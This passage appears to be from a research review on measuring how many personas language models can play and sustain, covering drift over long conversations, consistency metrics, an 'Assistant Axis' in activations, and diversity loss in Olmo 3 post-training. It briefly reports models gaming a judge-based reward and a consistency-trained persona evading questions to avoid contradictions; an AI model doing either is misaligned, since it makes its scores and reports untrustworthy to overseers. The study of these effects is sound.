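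The same personas ranked products correctly 72% to 85% of the time, so a test of individual predictions would have missed the collapse. Much of that accuracy can come from knowing what most people like. If nearly everyone prefers a sturdy kettle to a leaky one, a model can predict nearly every customer's choice without telling customers apart. *Item-Mean Surrogates* found a related pattern across 133 survey questions. The model's errors tended to be larger where people's answers varied more (a correlation of 0.71), as they would if it gave everyone the average answer.

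The method may explain part of the gap, because the real customers' positions come from their reviews, while the personas' positions come from reactions to test products. If converting those reactions into ratings blurs small differences, the personas will look more alike than they are.

### Coverage of human writing

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) uses a set of human texts as the reference. The texts came from three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten words as different in meaning as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. For each task, the researchers split the human texts into two equal halves. They used one half to define the neighbourhoods and the other to estimate the coverage a fresh sample of people would achieve, so the human score was not guaranteed to be 1.00.

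They turned every text into an embedding and gave all neighbourhoods the same radius ε, the median distance from a human text to its 15th nearest neighbour. With H as the human texts and M as an equal number of model texts, they computed

Coverage = share of texts in H that lie within ε of some text in M

In-boundary rate = share of texts in M that lie within ε of some text in H

Suppose four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows, making a swing and wearing the rope as a belt, and a model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model's ideas match every human idea except the belt, so coverage is 3/4. None of the people suggested anything like the lash, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

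The averages for five open models released in 2024 and early 2025 were:

| | Uses for a rope | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Coverage, people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
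| In-boundary rate, people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

The models stayed inside the human range more reliably than people did, but covered much less of it. Raising the temperature increased coverage but somewhat lowered the in-boundary rate. Absolute coverage depends on the radius and the embedding model, but every language model covered less than the human sample under all three embedding models that Yang and colleagues tried.

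With 2,000 stories, the gap was widest for unusual texts. The model with the best coverage of fan fiction reached 62% as many human texts as the human sample did, but only 41% as many among the most unusual 30%. With 200 stories, the figures were 54% overall and 61% for unusual texts, so the extra stories increased the human sample's coverage of unusual texts more than the model's. Pooling the output of all five models at both temperatures gave ten times as much output as one human sample but still covered less.

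The fan fiction the model missed was less conventional. A Harry Potter character was named in 89% of the human passages it reached, compared with 60% of those it missed. The missed passages had more sentence fragments and were twice as likely to include characters from outside the series. The set-up may explain some of this, since the models wrote complete stories for a prompt while the human texts were excerpts written for a fan community.

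To check what counts as a match, two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of texts. For the rope task, they judged 77% of the covered human answers clearly similar to the nearest model answer, compared with 23% of the uncovered ones. For fan fiction, they judged only 43% of the covered passages clearly similar in style and 32% in events. Coverage is therefore a generous measure for fiction, because a model can cover a passage without reproducing its author's voice.

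Yang and colleagues gave the models no personas, so their results describe default behaviour, but the same method would work for replies to persona prompts. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the average distance among a model's own texts correlated with its coverage of human writing, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.89 depending on the task and the embedding model. A model with more varied output usually covers more human writing, but measuring coverage adds information that a diversity index lacks, because the index does not show which people the model misses.

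## Measuring whether a character lasts through a conversation

Most of the scores so far come from a single reply given right after the persona prompt. After fifty turns, that prompt is a few lines at the top of a long transcript, and the rest may be text that any assistant could have written, such as recipes and travel tips. A model predicts each reply from the whole transcript, so its default voice may become more likely as the conversation goes on.

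*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift of this kind in 2024, within eight rounds of Llama 2 70B conversing with itself. Newer studies measure how far the drift goes over longer conversations.

### What a test needs

A test of persistence needs many turns and the same probe at several points. *SPASM* (2026) puts a few questions to a simulated client before a conversation and again at set turns. With e_t as the embedding of an answer at turn t and e_0 as that of the original answer, the drift is

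Drift_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_0)

Repeated answers from fresh conversations give a baseline for chance variation in wording.

The topic also has to stay comparable, because a drummer answering a question about tax sounds less like a drummer than one talking about touring. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) followed five personas through a nine-turn discussion. Whenever a moderator put the same challenge to all of them, their messages became more alike for a while and then diverged again. A researcher who introduced a shared question only late in the conversation could mistake this temporary similarity for a loss of character. Every persona should therefore get the same user messages and the same probes. Lu and colleagues found that even drift in a model's activations depends on the topic.

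*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) distinguishes persistence within a conversation from stability between conversations. Checkpoint B's drummer, who is chatty in some runs and shy in others, could pass a test of persistence by staying the same within each run.

### Three measures of consistency

Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues defined three measures of persona consistency in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. One model plays a person and another plays the conversation partner. Llama 3.1 70B acts as the judge, J, which compares two texts and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they aren't. P is the persona prompt, and r₁ … r_T are the persona's lines.

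- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that agree with the persona prompt: (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ).
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that agree with everything the persona said earlier: (1/(T−1)) Σ_{t≥2} min_{i<t} J(rᵢ, rₜ). Because of the minimum, one conflict is enough for a line to count as 0.
- **Q&A consistency** uses K multiple-choice questions about the persona, which the model answers after each turn: (1/TK) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ). Here aₖ is the correct answer according to the prompt, and âₜₖ is the model's answer after turn t.

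One of their sample conversations shows how the first two measures can give different results. The persona prompt describes Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery as a sustainability coordinator, but in the conversation he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The judge marked the first two of his five lines as contradictions but accepted the other three, in which he talks about his charity's work, probably because it saw each line in isolation. He scored 0.6 for prompt-to-line consistency despite having the wrong job throughout. His line-to-line consistency would probably be high, because the invented life is coherent.

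Line-to-line consistency measures whether some character lasts, even if it is the wrong one. As conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B got longer, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell while line-to-line consistency rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that break the persona are generally consistent with one another.

Q&A consistency has a different weakness. The software repeats the persona description with each question, so a correct answer may only show that the model can read the description. *Stable Personas* found a large gap between how personas rated themselves and how judge models rated their conversations. Personas with strong symptoms of attention deficit disorder rated their symptoms at 28.2 out of 36 after six turns and 28.4 after eighteen, while the judges' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The judged difference between the strongest and weakest personas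 shrank from 17.4 points to 13.7, so the personas became less distinct in a way that a questionnaire would not detect. Part of the decline may have occurred because the conversations drifted to topics that don't reveal symptoms, or because the judges had more text to read at each checkpoint.

### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues tested three roles: a chat partner with a detailed life story, a student with one of 27 learning styles, and a therapy patient with one of 100 conditions. In a typical failure, a depressed patient becomes cheerful after a few turns.

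To validate the judge, people rated the consistency of lines from 75 conversations. In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time and people agreed with one another 73% of the time, but the text gives 77% and 69%. In both versions, the judge matches people's ratings better than a typical person does, but the low agreement among people suggests that consistency is partly a matter of opinion. For Q&A consistency in casual chat, the judge agreed with people only 50% of the time.

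They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning that used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. These are the prompt-to-line scores:

| Role | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

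The paper summarises this as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%, but the reductions calculated from the table are larger. The share of inconsistent lines fell by 72% for the patient and by at least 95% for the other two roles. For the chat partner, fine-tuning alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The same judge model supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge accepts.

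The effect of conversation length depended on the role. The original model's score as a patient fell from 0.74 in conversations of 10 lines to 0.57 in conversations of 60 lines, while its score as a student barely changed and its score as a chat partner rose. After training, the patient's score fell only from 0.95 to 0.88. These averages cover whole conversations, so they understate how much consistency the patient had lost by the end. If the first 40 lines of the original model's 60-line patient conversations scored the same as its separate 40-line ones (0.64), the last 20 lines averaged about 0.44.

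Larger models had the same trouble playing patients. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.64 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.46, though both scored at least 0.97 as chat partners.

### Consistency through evasion

A persona can avoid contradicting itself by saying very little. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a 50-turn interrogation. A questioner model asks ten questions about the persona's life, follows up on the answers, and repeats the original ten questions at the end. The questioning can expose contradictions that only appear when three or more answers are compared. For example, one persona named a spouse, later said this spouse had died in 2004, and then dated the marriage certificate to 2018.

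Their score for internal consistency is the harmonic mean of two shares, the turns with a substantive answer (S_coop) and the turns without a contradiction (S_nc):

IC = 2 · S_coop · S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc)

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. Kim and colleagues interviewed 63 people in the same way and tested ten personas from each of eight sources, including the model that Abdulhai and colleagues had trained:

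| | No contradiction | Substantive answers | Internal consistency | Same answer when asked again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Model trained for consistency | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The trained model rarely contradicted itself, but most of its replies were irrelevant to the question, which shows that a character can score high on consistency while barely answering questions. Kim and colleagues did not test the original Llama model, so it is unclear whether the training made the model evasive. The comparison with the last two rows is also uneven, because the much newer Gemini 3 Flash played those personas.

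### Fidelity over a hundred rounds

When two models talk to each other, one can pull the other out of character. In one sample from Abdulhai and colleagues, an artistic woman from Duluth and a community liaison from West Virginia borrowed each other's details until both repeated the same sentence about Duluth's parks. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by taking the user's messages from a fixed list. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of over 100 rounds. Each model also had the same conversations without a persona.

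Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were real users' requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added the same test questions at each cut, so the answers could not affect the rest of the conversation.

In conversations made up of requests, fidelity was significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered, while in interviews it was significantly lower only in the final rounds. The personas' Big Five scores moved away from the characters' known profiles and towards the same model's scores without a persona. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a persona's answers from the model's default answers (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%). After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma, playing Lestat, answered a question about drugs by describing himself as a safe and helpful AI assistant.

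All the models lost some fidelity, but larger ones lost less. The conversations fitted easily within the models' context limits, so the persona prompt was still available. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the prompt's influence. Models may do worse with invented personas, because these famous characters probably appeared in the models' training data.

A model's default voice can also change during a conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially from their usual assistant manner. A persona at turn 100 should therefore be compared with the default voice at turn 100, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues' design allows.

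### Counting the personas that remain

A researcher can include persistence in a measure of diversity in two simple ways. One is to ask every persona the same questions at turn 1 and at a later turn k, and compute an index such as the Vendi Score on the answers from each turn. The other is to count only the personas whose replies a classifier still attributes to the right persona at turn k.

*Back in Style* (2026) uses a measure that could replace the classifier. For each persona, it takes the average similarity among that persona's own conversations and subtracts their average similarity to other personas' conversations. An anxious customer played by GPT-4o mini scored 0.618 − 0.469 = 0.149. A persona that scores zero or less is indistinguishable from the others, so a researcher could count the personas that still score clearly above zero at turn k.

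The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A model plays 50 personas, and a classifier attributes all 50 correctly at turn 1 but only 20 at turn 40. The diversity that remains depends on what happened to the other 30:

| What happened to the other 30 | Still attributed correctly | Effective number at turn 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They all became the default Assistant | 20 | 6.5 |
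| They became copies of the remaining 20 | 20 | 19.6 |
| They became 30 new, distinct characters | 20 | 50 |

The effective numbers are Hill numbers of order 1, calculated as if different characters had nothing in common. In the first row, the Assistant gives 60% of the replies and each of the 20 surviving personas gives 2%, so the effective number is exp(−0.6 log 0.6 − 20 × 0.02 log 0.02), or 6.5. The second row assumes that the copies are spread as evenly as possible.

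The attribution count is the same in every row, and the index in the last row doesn't show that most of the assigned personas are gone. A study should therefore report both. The results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the first row is the most realistic.

The classifier can also fail for reasons unrelated to character. If it was trained on replies from turn 1, it may misclassify later replies just because they are shorter or refer back to the conversation. Training a second classifier on replies from turn k can help check this. If the second classifier can tell all 50 personas apart in new conversations, the personas are still distinct at turn k, even if they have changed since turn 1.

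### Consistency and caricature

Real people change their minds and moods, so a persona with a perfect consistency score may be a caricature. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat identity as static and may penalise justified change. One of their simulated patients, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is less put together than he pretends to be. The judge marked this as inconsistent, though such a man might plausibly say it eventually.

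Human data support the objection. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users varied more than simulated users, both from one conversation to another and from person to person. A population can therefore be diverse even when each person in it varies. In Kim and colleagues' interrogations, people contradicted themselves slightly more often than most of the simulated personas did.

Counting the personas that a classifier recognises has the same problem, because exaggerated traits make a persona easier to recognise. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4Sim*, deal with this by scoring a model against people and penalising deviations in both directions:

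Similarity = 1 − |C_model − C_people| / C_people

C measures how well software can tell from writing style whether two texts come from the same speaker. Qwen3-1.7B's personas were easier to tell apart than people were, which lowered its similarity score to 0.919. A model could still get a perfect score by varying as much as people do but in unrealistic ways.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether software could match a persona description to the right conversation. The conversations were between people chatting under assigned profiles, and each pool contained 1,000 wrong ones. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right conversation's rank) was only about 0.3. Even people playing a persona are often hard to identify, so a turn-k count should use the recognition rate for personas played by people as its benchmark.

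Some facts about a persona should never change, however. Kim and colleagues count contradictions only in factual content, such as age and occupation, and exclude personality, preferences and speaking style. A patient may gradually open up to a therapist, but one persona's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944, which is clearly a failure.

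## Mapping 275 roles in a model's internal activations

Lu and colleagues studied models' internal activations, whereas all the tests of persistence so far rely on what the model writes. They had three post-trained models play 275 characters, which they call roles, and used the activations to map how the characters relate to one another. They call this map persona space.

### From roles to vectors

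The roles range from ordinary jobs, such as teacher and bartender, to fantastical beings, such as ghost and leviathan. Each role has five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), and the models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt. Each model therefore gave 1,200 replies per role and 330,000 in total.

A judge model graded each reply from 0 to 3. A refusal gets 0, and a reply that declines the role but offers help gets 1. A reply gets 2 if the model identifies itself as an AI but shows some of the role's attributes, and 3 if it plays the role fully. The scores effectively form three labels: not role-playing (0 or 1), somewhat (2) and fully (3).

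The next step turns the replies into one list of numbers per role. Let h_{i,t} be the activations at one layer for token t of reply i, Tᵢ the length of the reply, and n the number of replies with a given label. The role vector is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ h_{i,t}

Because every role answers the same questions, averaging removes much of the effect of topic. Each role can have separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so 275 roles can produce up to 550 vectors.

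Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the main ways the vectors differ. It subtracts their average, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. In an invented example with only two activations per role, a judge is at (3, 1), an accountant at (3, −1), a pirate at (−3, 1) and a ghost at (−3, −1). The variance is 9 along the first direction and 1 along the second, so the first component explains 90% of the total variance.

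In the real models, a few components explain most of the variance among thousands of activations:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components that explain 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| The same for 240 character traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which the models expressed or suppressed traits such as "calm" or "acerbic".

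### Counting the roles a model adopts

The judge's labels also provide a simple count of personas. If f_r is the share of replies that play role r fully, the number of adopted roles is

A = Σ_r 1[f_r ≥ c]

where c is a cut-off such as 0.5. A researcher could compute A for successive checkpoints with the same prompts. Averaging f_r over all roles would lose information, because an average of 0.6 could mean that the model plays every role 60% of the time or that it always plays 60% of the roles and never plays the rest.

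The number of role vectors is a poor substitute for A. Llama has the fewest, but a vector can be missing because the model played the role fully every time and so produced no vector for partial role-play. Since each role has at most two vectors, no more than 86 roles can be missing entirely from Llama's map, 51 from Gemma's and 43 from Qwen's.

Sample replies suggest that Llama takes on roles readily. Asked for its name while playing a planner, it answered Ethan Thompson. Qwen, playing a secretary, gave its name as Qwen. Gemma, playing a judge, called itself Judge LawBot and explained that it was an AI. Replies like Qwen's and Gemma's can't get a 3, however well the rest of the text fits the role.

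The judge's scale therefore partly measures whether the model stops identifying itself as an AI. A reply in the model's usual voice might get full marks as an "analyst" just because it doesn't mention being an AI. The judge also grades each role separately, so a model could get credit for both "evaluator" and "reviewer" with identical replies. To count distinct characters, one would also need to check that the roles can be told apart.

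In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure with Qwen3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The share of fully role-playing replies averaged 82% in languages that are common on the web, 68% in less common ones and 38% in rare ones. One model's measured range therefore depends heavily on the language of the test. Some of the decline may come from the machine-translated prompts, which no human checked, or from a judge that is less reliable in rare languages.

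### The Assistant Axis

In all three models, the leading component separates roles that resemble the default Assistant from roles that don't. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research, lists evaluator, consultant, analyst and generalist at one end, and ghost, hermit, bohemian and leviathan at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlate at more than 0.92 between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, but in Gemma it runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

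Lu and colleagues also computed the direction more directly, by subtracting the average role vector from the average activations of the default Assistant. This difference is the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the leading component is above 0.71 in each model. They recommend using the Assistant Axis because the leading component may represent something else in other models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the leading component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

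To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations while the models wrote. They used 50 roles already close to the Assistant and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen, playing a debugger, first gave its name as Qwen, then as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and with stronger steering as C-17, who prays to the god of the code.

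At the extreme away from the Assistant, however, Llama and Gemma both shifted to a mystical, theatrical voice across different roles, so moving away from the Assistant does not steadily increase the variety of characters.

Computing the axis requires far less data than the full map. Yoo and colleagues computed an English axis from 30 roles and 50 questions. Its cosine similarity to the published axis was 0.964, about the same as between two of their own runs (0.969). *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from four personas. Counting dimensions requires more roles, because 30 vectors can vary in at most 29 directions.

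### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

Lu and colleagues compared the maps for the base and post-trained "instruct" versions of Gemma 2 27B. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two versions. The vectors for each role were nearly identical, with similarities above 0.99.

But the base model only processed replies that the instruct model had written, so the match shows that both versions represent the same text in similar ways. This is weak evidence about which characters the base model would play. The base model may have characters that the instruct model never writes, and neither map would include them. It may also recognise a well-played hermit without being able to sustain the role.

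The 0.99 figure is less impressive than it looks, because activations usually share a large part whatever the text. If that shared part has length 10, and each role adds a part of length 1 that is perpendicular to it and to the other roles' parts, any two roles have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or 0.99. The component similarities are more informative, since PCA subtracts the average first.

A better comparison would have each version write its own replies, with the base model continuing a transcript, and then have each version process both sets. If the maps differ on the same text, the change is in how the models represent it, whereas if they differ only when each version processes its own text, the change is in what the models write.

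Lu and colleagues added the axis from instruct models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction therefore affects which characters a base model writes, before post-training associates it with an AI assistant.

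*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested the reverse transfer with Olmo 3. Directions for single traits, taken from checkpoints early in pre-training, still steered the fully post-trained model, though post-training weakened the effect, mainly at the DPO stage. Both results suggest that post-training keeps much of the model's internal representation of personas, but neither measures how many personas the model can still play.

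### Drift during conversations

The axis can also track a model's default persona through a conversation. If h̄ is the average activation over a reply and a is the axis, the reply's position is

p = (h̄ · a) / ‖a‖

A high value means the activations are Assistant-like. Lu and colleagues used this value to measure drift in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. Another model played the user, following one of 20 handwritten profiles. The tested model had no system prompt.

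Coding conversations stayed in the Assistant's range. Writing conversations mostly did too, though Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. All three models moved well away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

To find out which messages cause this, they computed embeddings of 15,000 user messages and used them to predict the position of the next reply. The model tended to stay near the Assistant after requests for bounded tasks, technical questions, editing requests and practical how-to questions. Replies were furthest from the Assistant after users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a specific authorial voice, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, or demanded to know what its experience is like.

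The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only about 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply, so a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. An apparent gradual loss of character may largely be a response to increasingly personal questions, although earlier turns still matter indirectly because they shape what the user asks next. Repeated test questions like those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues would help distinguish gradual loss of character from a response to the questions.

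Fifteen turns is also short for a coding session. In the longer sessions of *ContextEcho*, which measured behaviour instead of activations, some models drifted almost immediately and others only after tens of steps. Mostly, their self-descriptions and tone changed. However, the models were continuing transcripts produced by other models, which may have pulled them towards another model's voice.

An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, so a position on the axis doesn't identify which character has replaced it. A low position may not mean that the character has changed at all. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default replies in all 30 other languages they tested were less Assistant-like on the English axis than its English replies. The axis also varied with the language. Its cosine similarity to the English axis was 0.91 for Spanish but only 0.38 for Swahili. Two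 Swahili runs agreed at 0.89, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the low Swahili figure.

### Dimensions and the number of characters

A persona can be a combination of positions on several components, so the 4 components in Gemma and the 19 in Llama could distinguish far more than 4 and 19 personas. If a model can hold three distinguishable levels on each component, 4 components allow 81 combinations and 19 allow more than a billion. The 70% threshold also leaves out real differences. In the example with four roles, one component passes the threshold, but the judge and the accountant have the same position on that component.

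A dimension count can also stay the same while characters converge. If every role vector moved halfway towards the average, the roles would be much more alike, but each component would still explain the same share of the variance, so the participation ratio would not change either. A comparison of checkpoints should therefore also report the distance between role vectors, relative to the variation among replies within a role.

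Dimension can even fall while the differences between personas' answers grow. The insecure-code fine-tuning in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* lowered Qwen3-235B's participation ratio by 10.5% at the final layer. But the same kind of fine-tuning increased the spread between personas' average answers to a moral questionnaire, by 70% on average across four model families. The answers moved to the ends of the scale and became less repeatable. A high dimension does not guarantee good role-play either, since MiniMax-M2-Her had one and still gave scattered questionnaire answers.

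Role vectors also don't show how often role-play fails. If a model plays a pirate in only 60 of 1,200 replies, the vector averages just those 60 and could look the same as that of a model that never fails. Partial role-play mixes the role with the Assistant, so including many such replies may make the map vary more along the Assistant direction and need fewer components. This could explain some of the difference between Llama and the other two models.

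The map also depends on the list of roles. Lu and colleagues wrote it with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, so it may favour characters that language models readily generate. The list contains many office jobs and many mythical beings, and a contrast between those groups could dominate the map of almost any model. If the list were 275 politicians, the leading component might separate left from right. The trait experiment offers some support for the result, because its leading component also has Assistant-like traits, such as calm and conscientious, at one end, but the list of traits came from the same model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete. Repeating the analysis with human-written characters, and with random halves of the list, would show how much the number of dimensions depends on the roles chosen.

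Persona space might not contain separate characters to count. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the evidence for a low-dimensional space promising but limited, and note that low dimension alone doesn't divide the space into discrete personas. They propose looking for regions that a model's activations tend to enter and are hard to push out of. They see partial evidence for at least three such regions, and the Assistant's is the best supported. One could test this by steering a model to a point between two roles, then removing the steering and letting the model continue. Its activations should settle near one of the roles if the roles are discrete, but could stay in between if they form a continuum.

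## How post-training reduces output diversity in Olmo 3

Lu and colleagues compared a base model with its finished chat version, so their results don't show what each training stage in between does. Researchers have studied the separate stages mostly by measuring output diversity, the variety among a model's replies to the same prompt. Post-training usually reduces output diversity, partly because of the mathematics of training on rewards.

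### Why rewards narrow a model's replies

In preference training and reinforcement learning, each reply y has a reward R(y). The reward may come from a model of people's preferences or from an automatic check. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, because a model that maximises reward alone can learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

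average reward − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence, which Paglieri and colleagues used to compare personas with an evenly spread set, here measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of π₀. A larger β means a weaker penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the best possible model is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(β R(y)) / Z

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(βR), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

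Suppose a prompt has two possible replies with equal starting probabilities, and one has a reward 1 point higher. Its probability rises to e/(1 + e), or 73%, at β = 1 and to 99.3% at β = 5. For a fixed difference in reward, the ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially with β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, even when the training algorithm works perfectly. The paper uses β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here, and gives 0.001 as an example of a low weight. At that weight, a reward gap of 0.01 makes the higher-reward reply about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

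The same arithmetic could affect characters. If a reward model scores advice 0.2 points lower when it comes from a gruff character than from a friendly one, and the two start out equally likely, then at β = 20 the gruff character ends up giving less than 2% of the replies.

Training doesn't change the relative odds of replies with equal rewards, whatever the value of β. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers to a maths problem are wrong, 36% are right by a common method and 4% are right by an unusual one. If every right answer gets the same reward, training removes the wrong answers and leaves the two methods at 90% and 10%. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore propose giving extra reward to good but unlikely replies. In this example, the unusual method would need an extra log(9)/β, or 0.11 points at β = 20, to become as common as the other.

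*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues from the formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because every reply that π₀ can produce keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak, since in the two-reply case at β = 20, the worse reply would appear about once in 485 million samples.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards less varied output to the goal of maximising average reward. A KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning doesn't use one, so the best strategy is to give only replies with the highest reward. If several replies tie, any mixture of them is equally good, so the theory doesn't determine how much variety will survive.

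DPO's objective has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty. SFT uses no reward, so the variety of a model's replies after SFT should depend on the variety of the examples it was trained to imitate.

### An early comparison of SFT and RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. It used versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, which corresponds to β = 20.

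Each model gave 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is a diversity measure averaged over the 500 sets of 16 replies. Across-input diversity is the same measure applied to one set containing one reply to each prompt. RLHF substantially reduced per-input diversity compared with SFT. Across-input diversity fell less, and only on some measures.

Across-input diversity would fall if a model used the same voice for everything, but a fixed layout or a few stock phrases could also lower it. RLHF also helped models cope with unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The comparison started from SFT models, so it doesn't show how much diversity SFT itself removes.

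### Thirteen Olmo 3 checkpoints

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras, covers that earlier step. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three Think checkpoints, three Instruct checkpoints and six RL-Zero models. Ettinger and colleagues built Think to reason at length before answering and Instruct to give short, direct replies. They made RL-Zero to let researchers study how a base model's training data affects reinforcement learning.

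The 15 tasks included summaries, programming, maths, stories and questions on contested topics. For most tasks, Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts and sampled 16 replies to each at temperature 0.6. They deleted Think's reasoning and compared only the final answers, using four measures:

- **Semantic diversity** is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two replies.
- **The Vendi Score** uses the same embeddings and can range from 1 to 16 here.
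- **Lexical diversity** is the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length.
- **Logical diversity** comes from a classifier that judges whether one reply implies or contradicts another. It is 0 if the replies imply one another, about 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications.

The next table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks:

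| | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity occurred during SFT, before any training with rewards. Only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote its roughly 2.3 million SFT examples. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that these models gave a narrow range of replies, which Think learned to copy.

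Instruct's SFT figure is the net effect of two rounds of SFT, because Instruct starts from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62% of its diversity. The second round used examples from a wider range of sources and raised diversity by 24 points, so more SFT can increase diversity. DPO then removed 23 points. The broader data are a plausible cause of the increase, but the second round also removed the reasoning and added examples of using software tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. DPO may have had little effect on Think because little diversity was left to remove.

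The changes during reinforcement learning were small on average, and with one training run per model they could be due to chance. But the loss was large on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. Even 1.8 may overstate the number of different answers, because sixteen rewordings of one answer would score 1.9 if each pair of embeddings had a similarity of 0.88, which is about Think's average.

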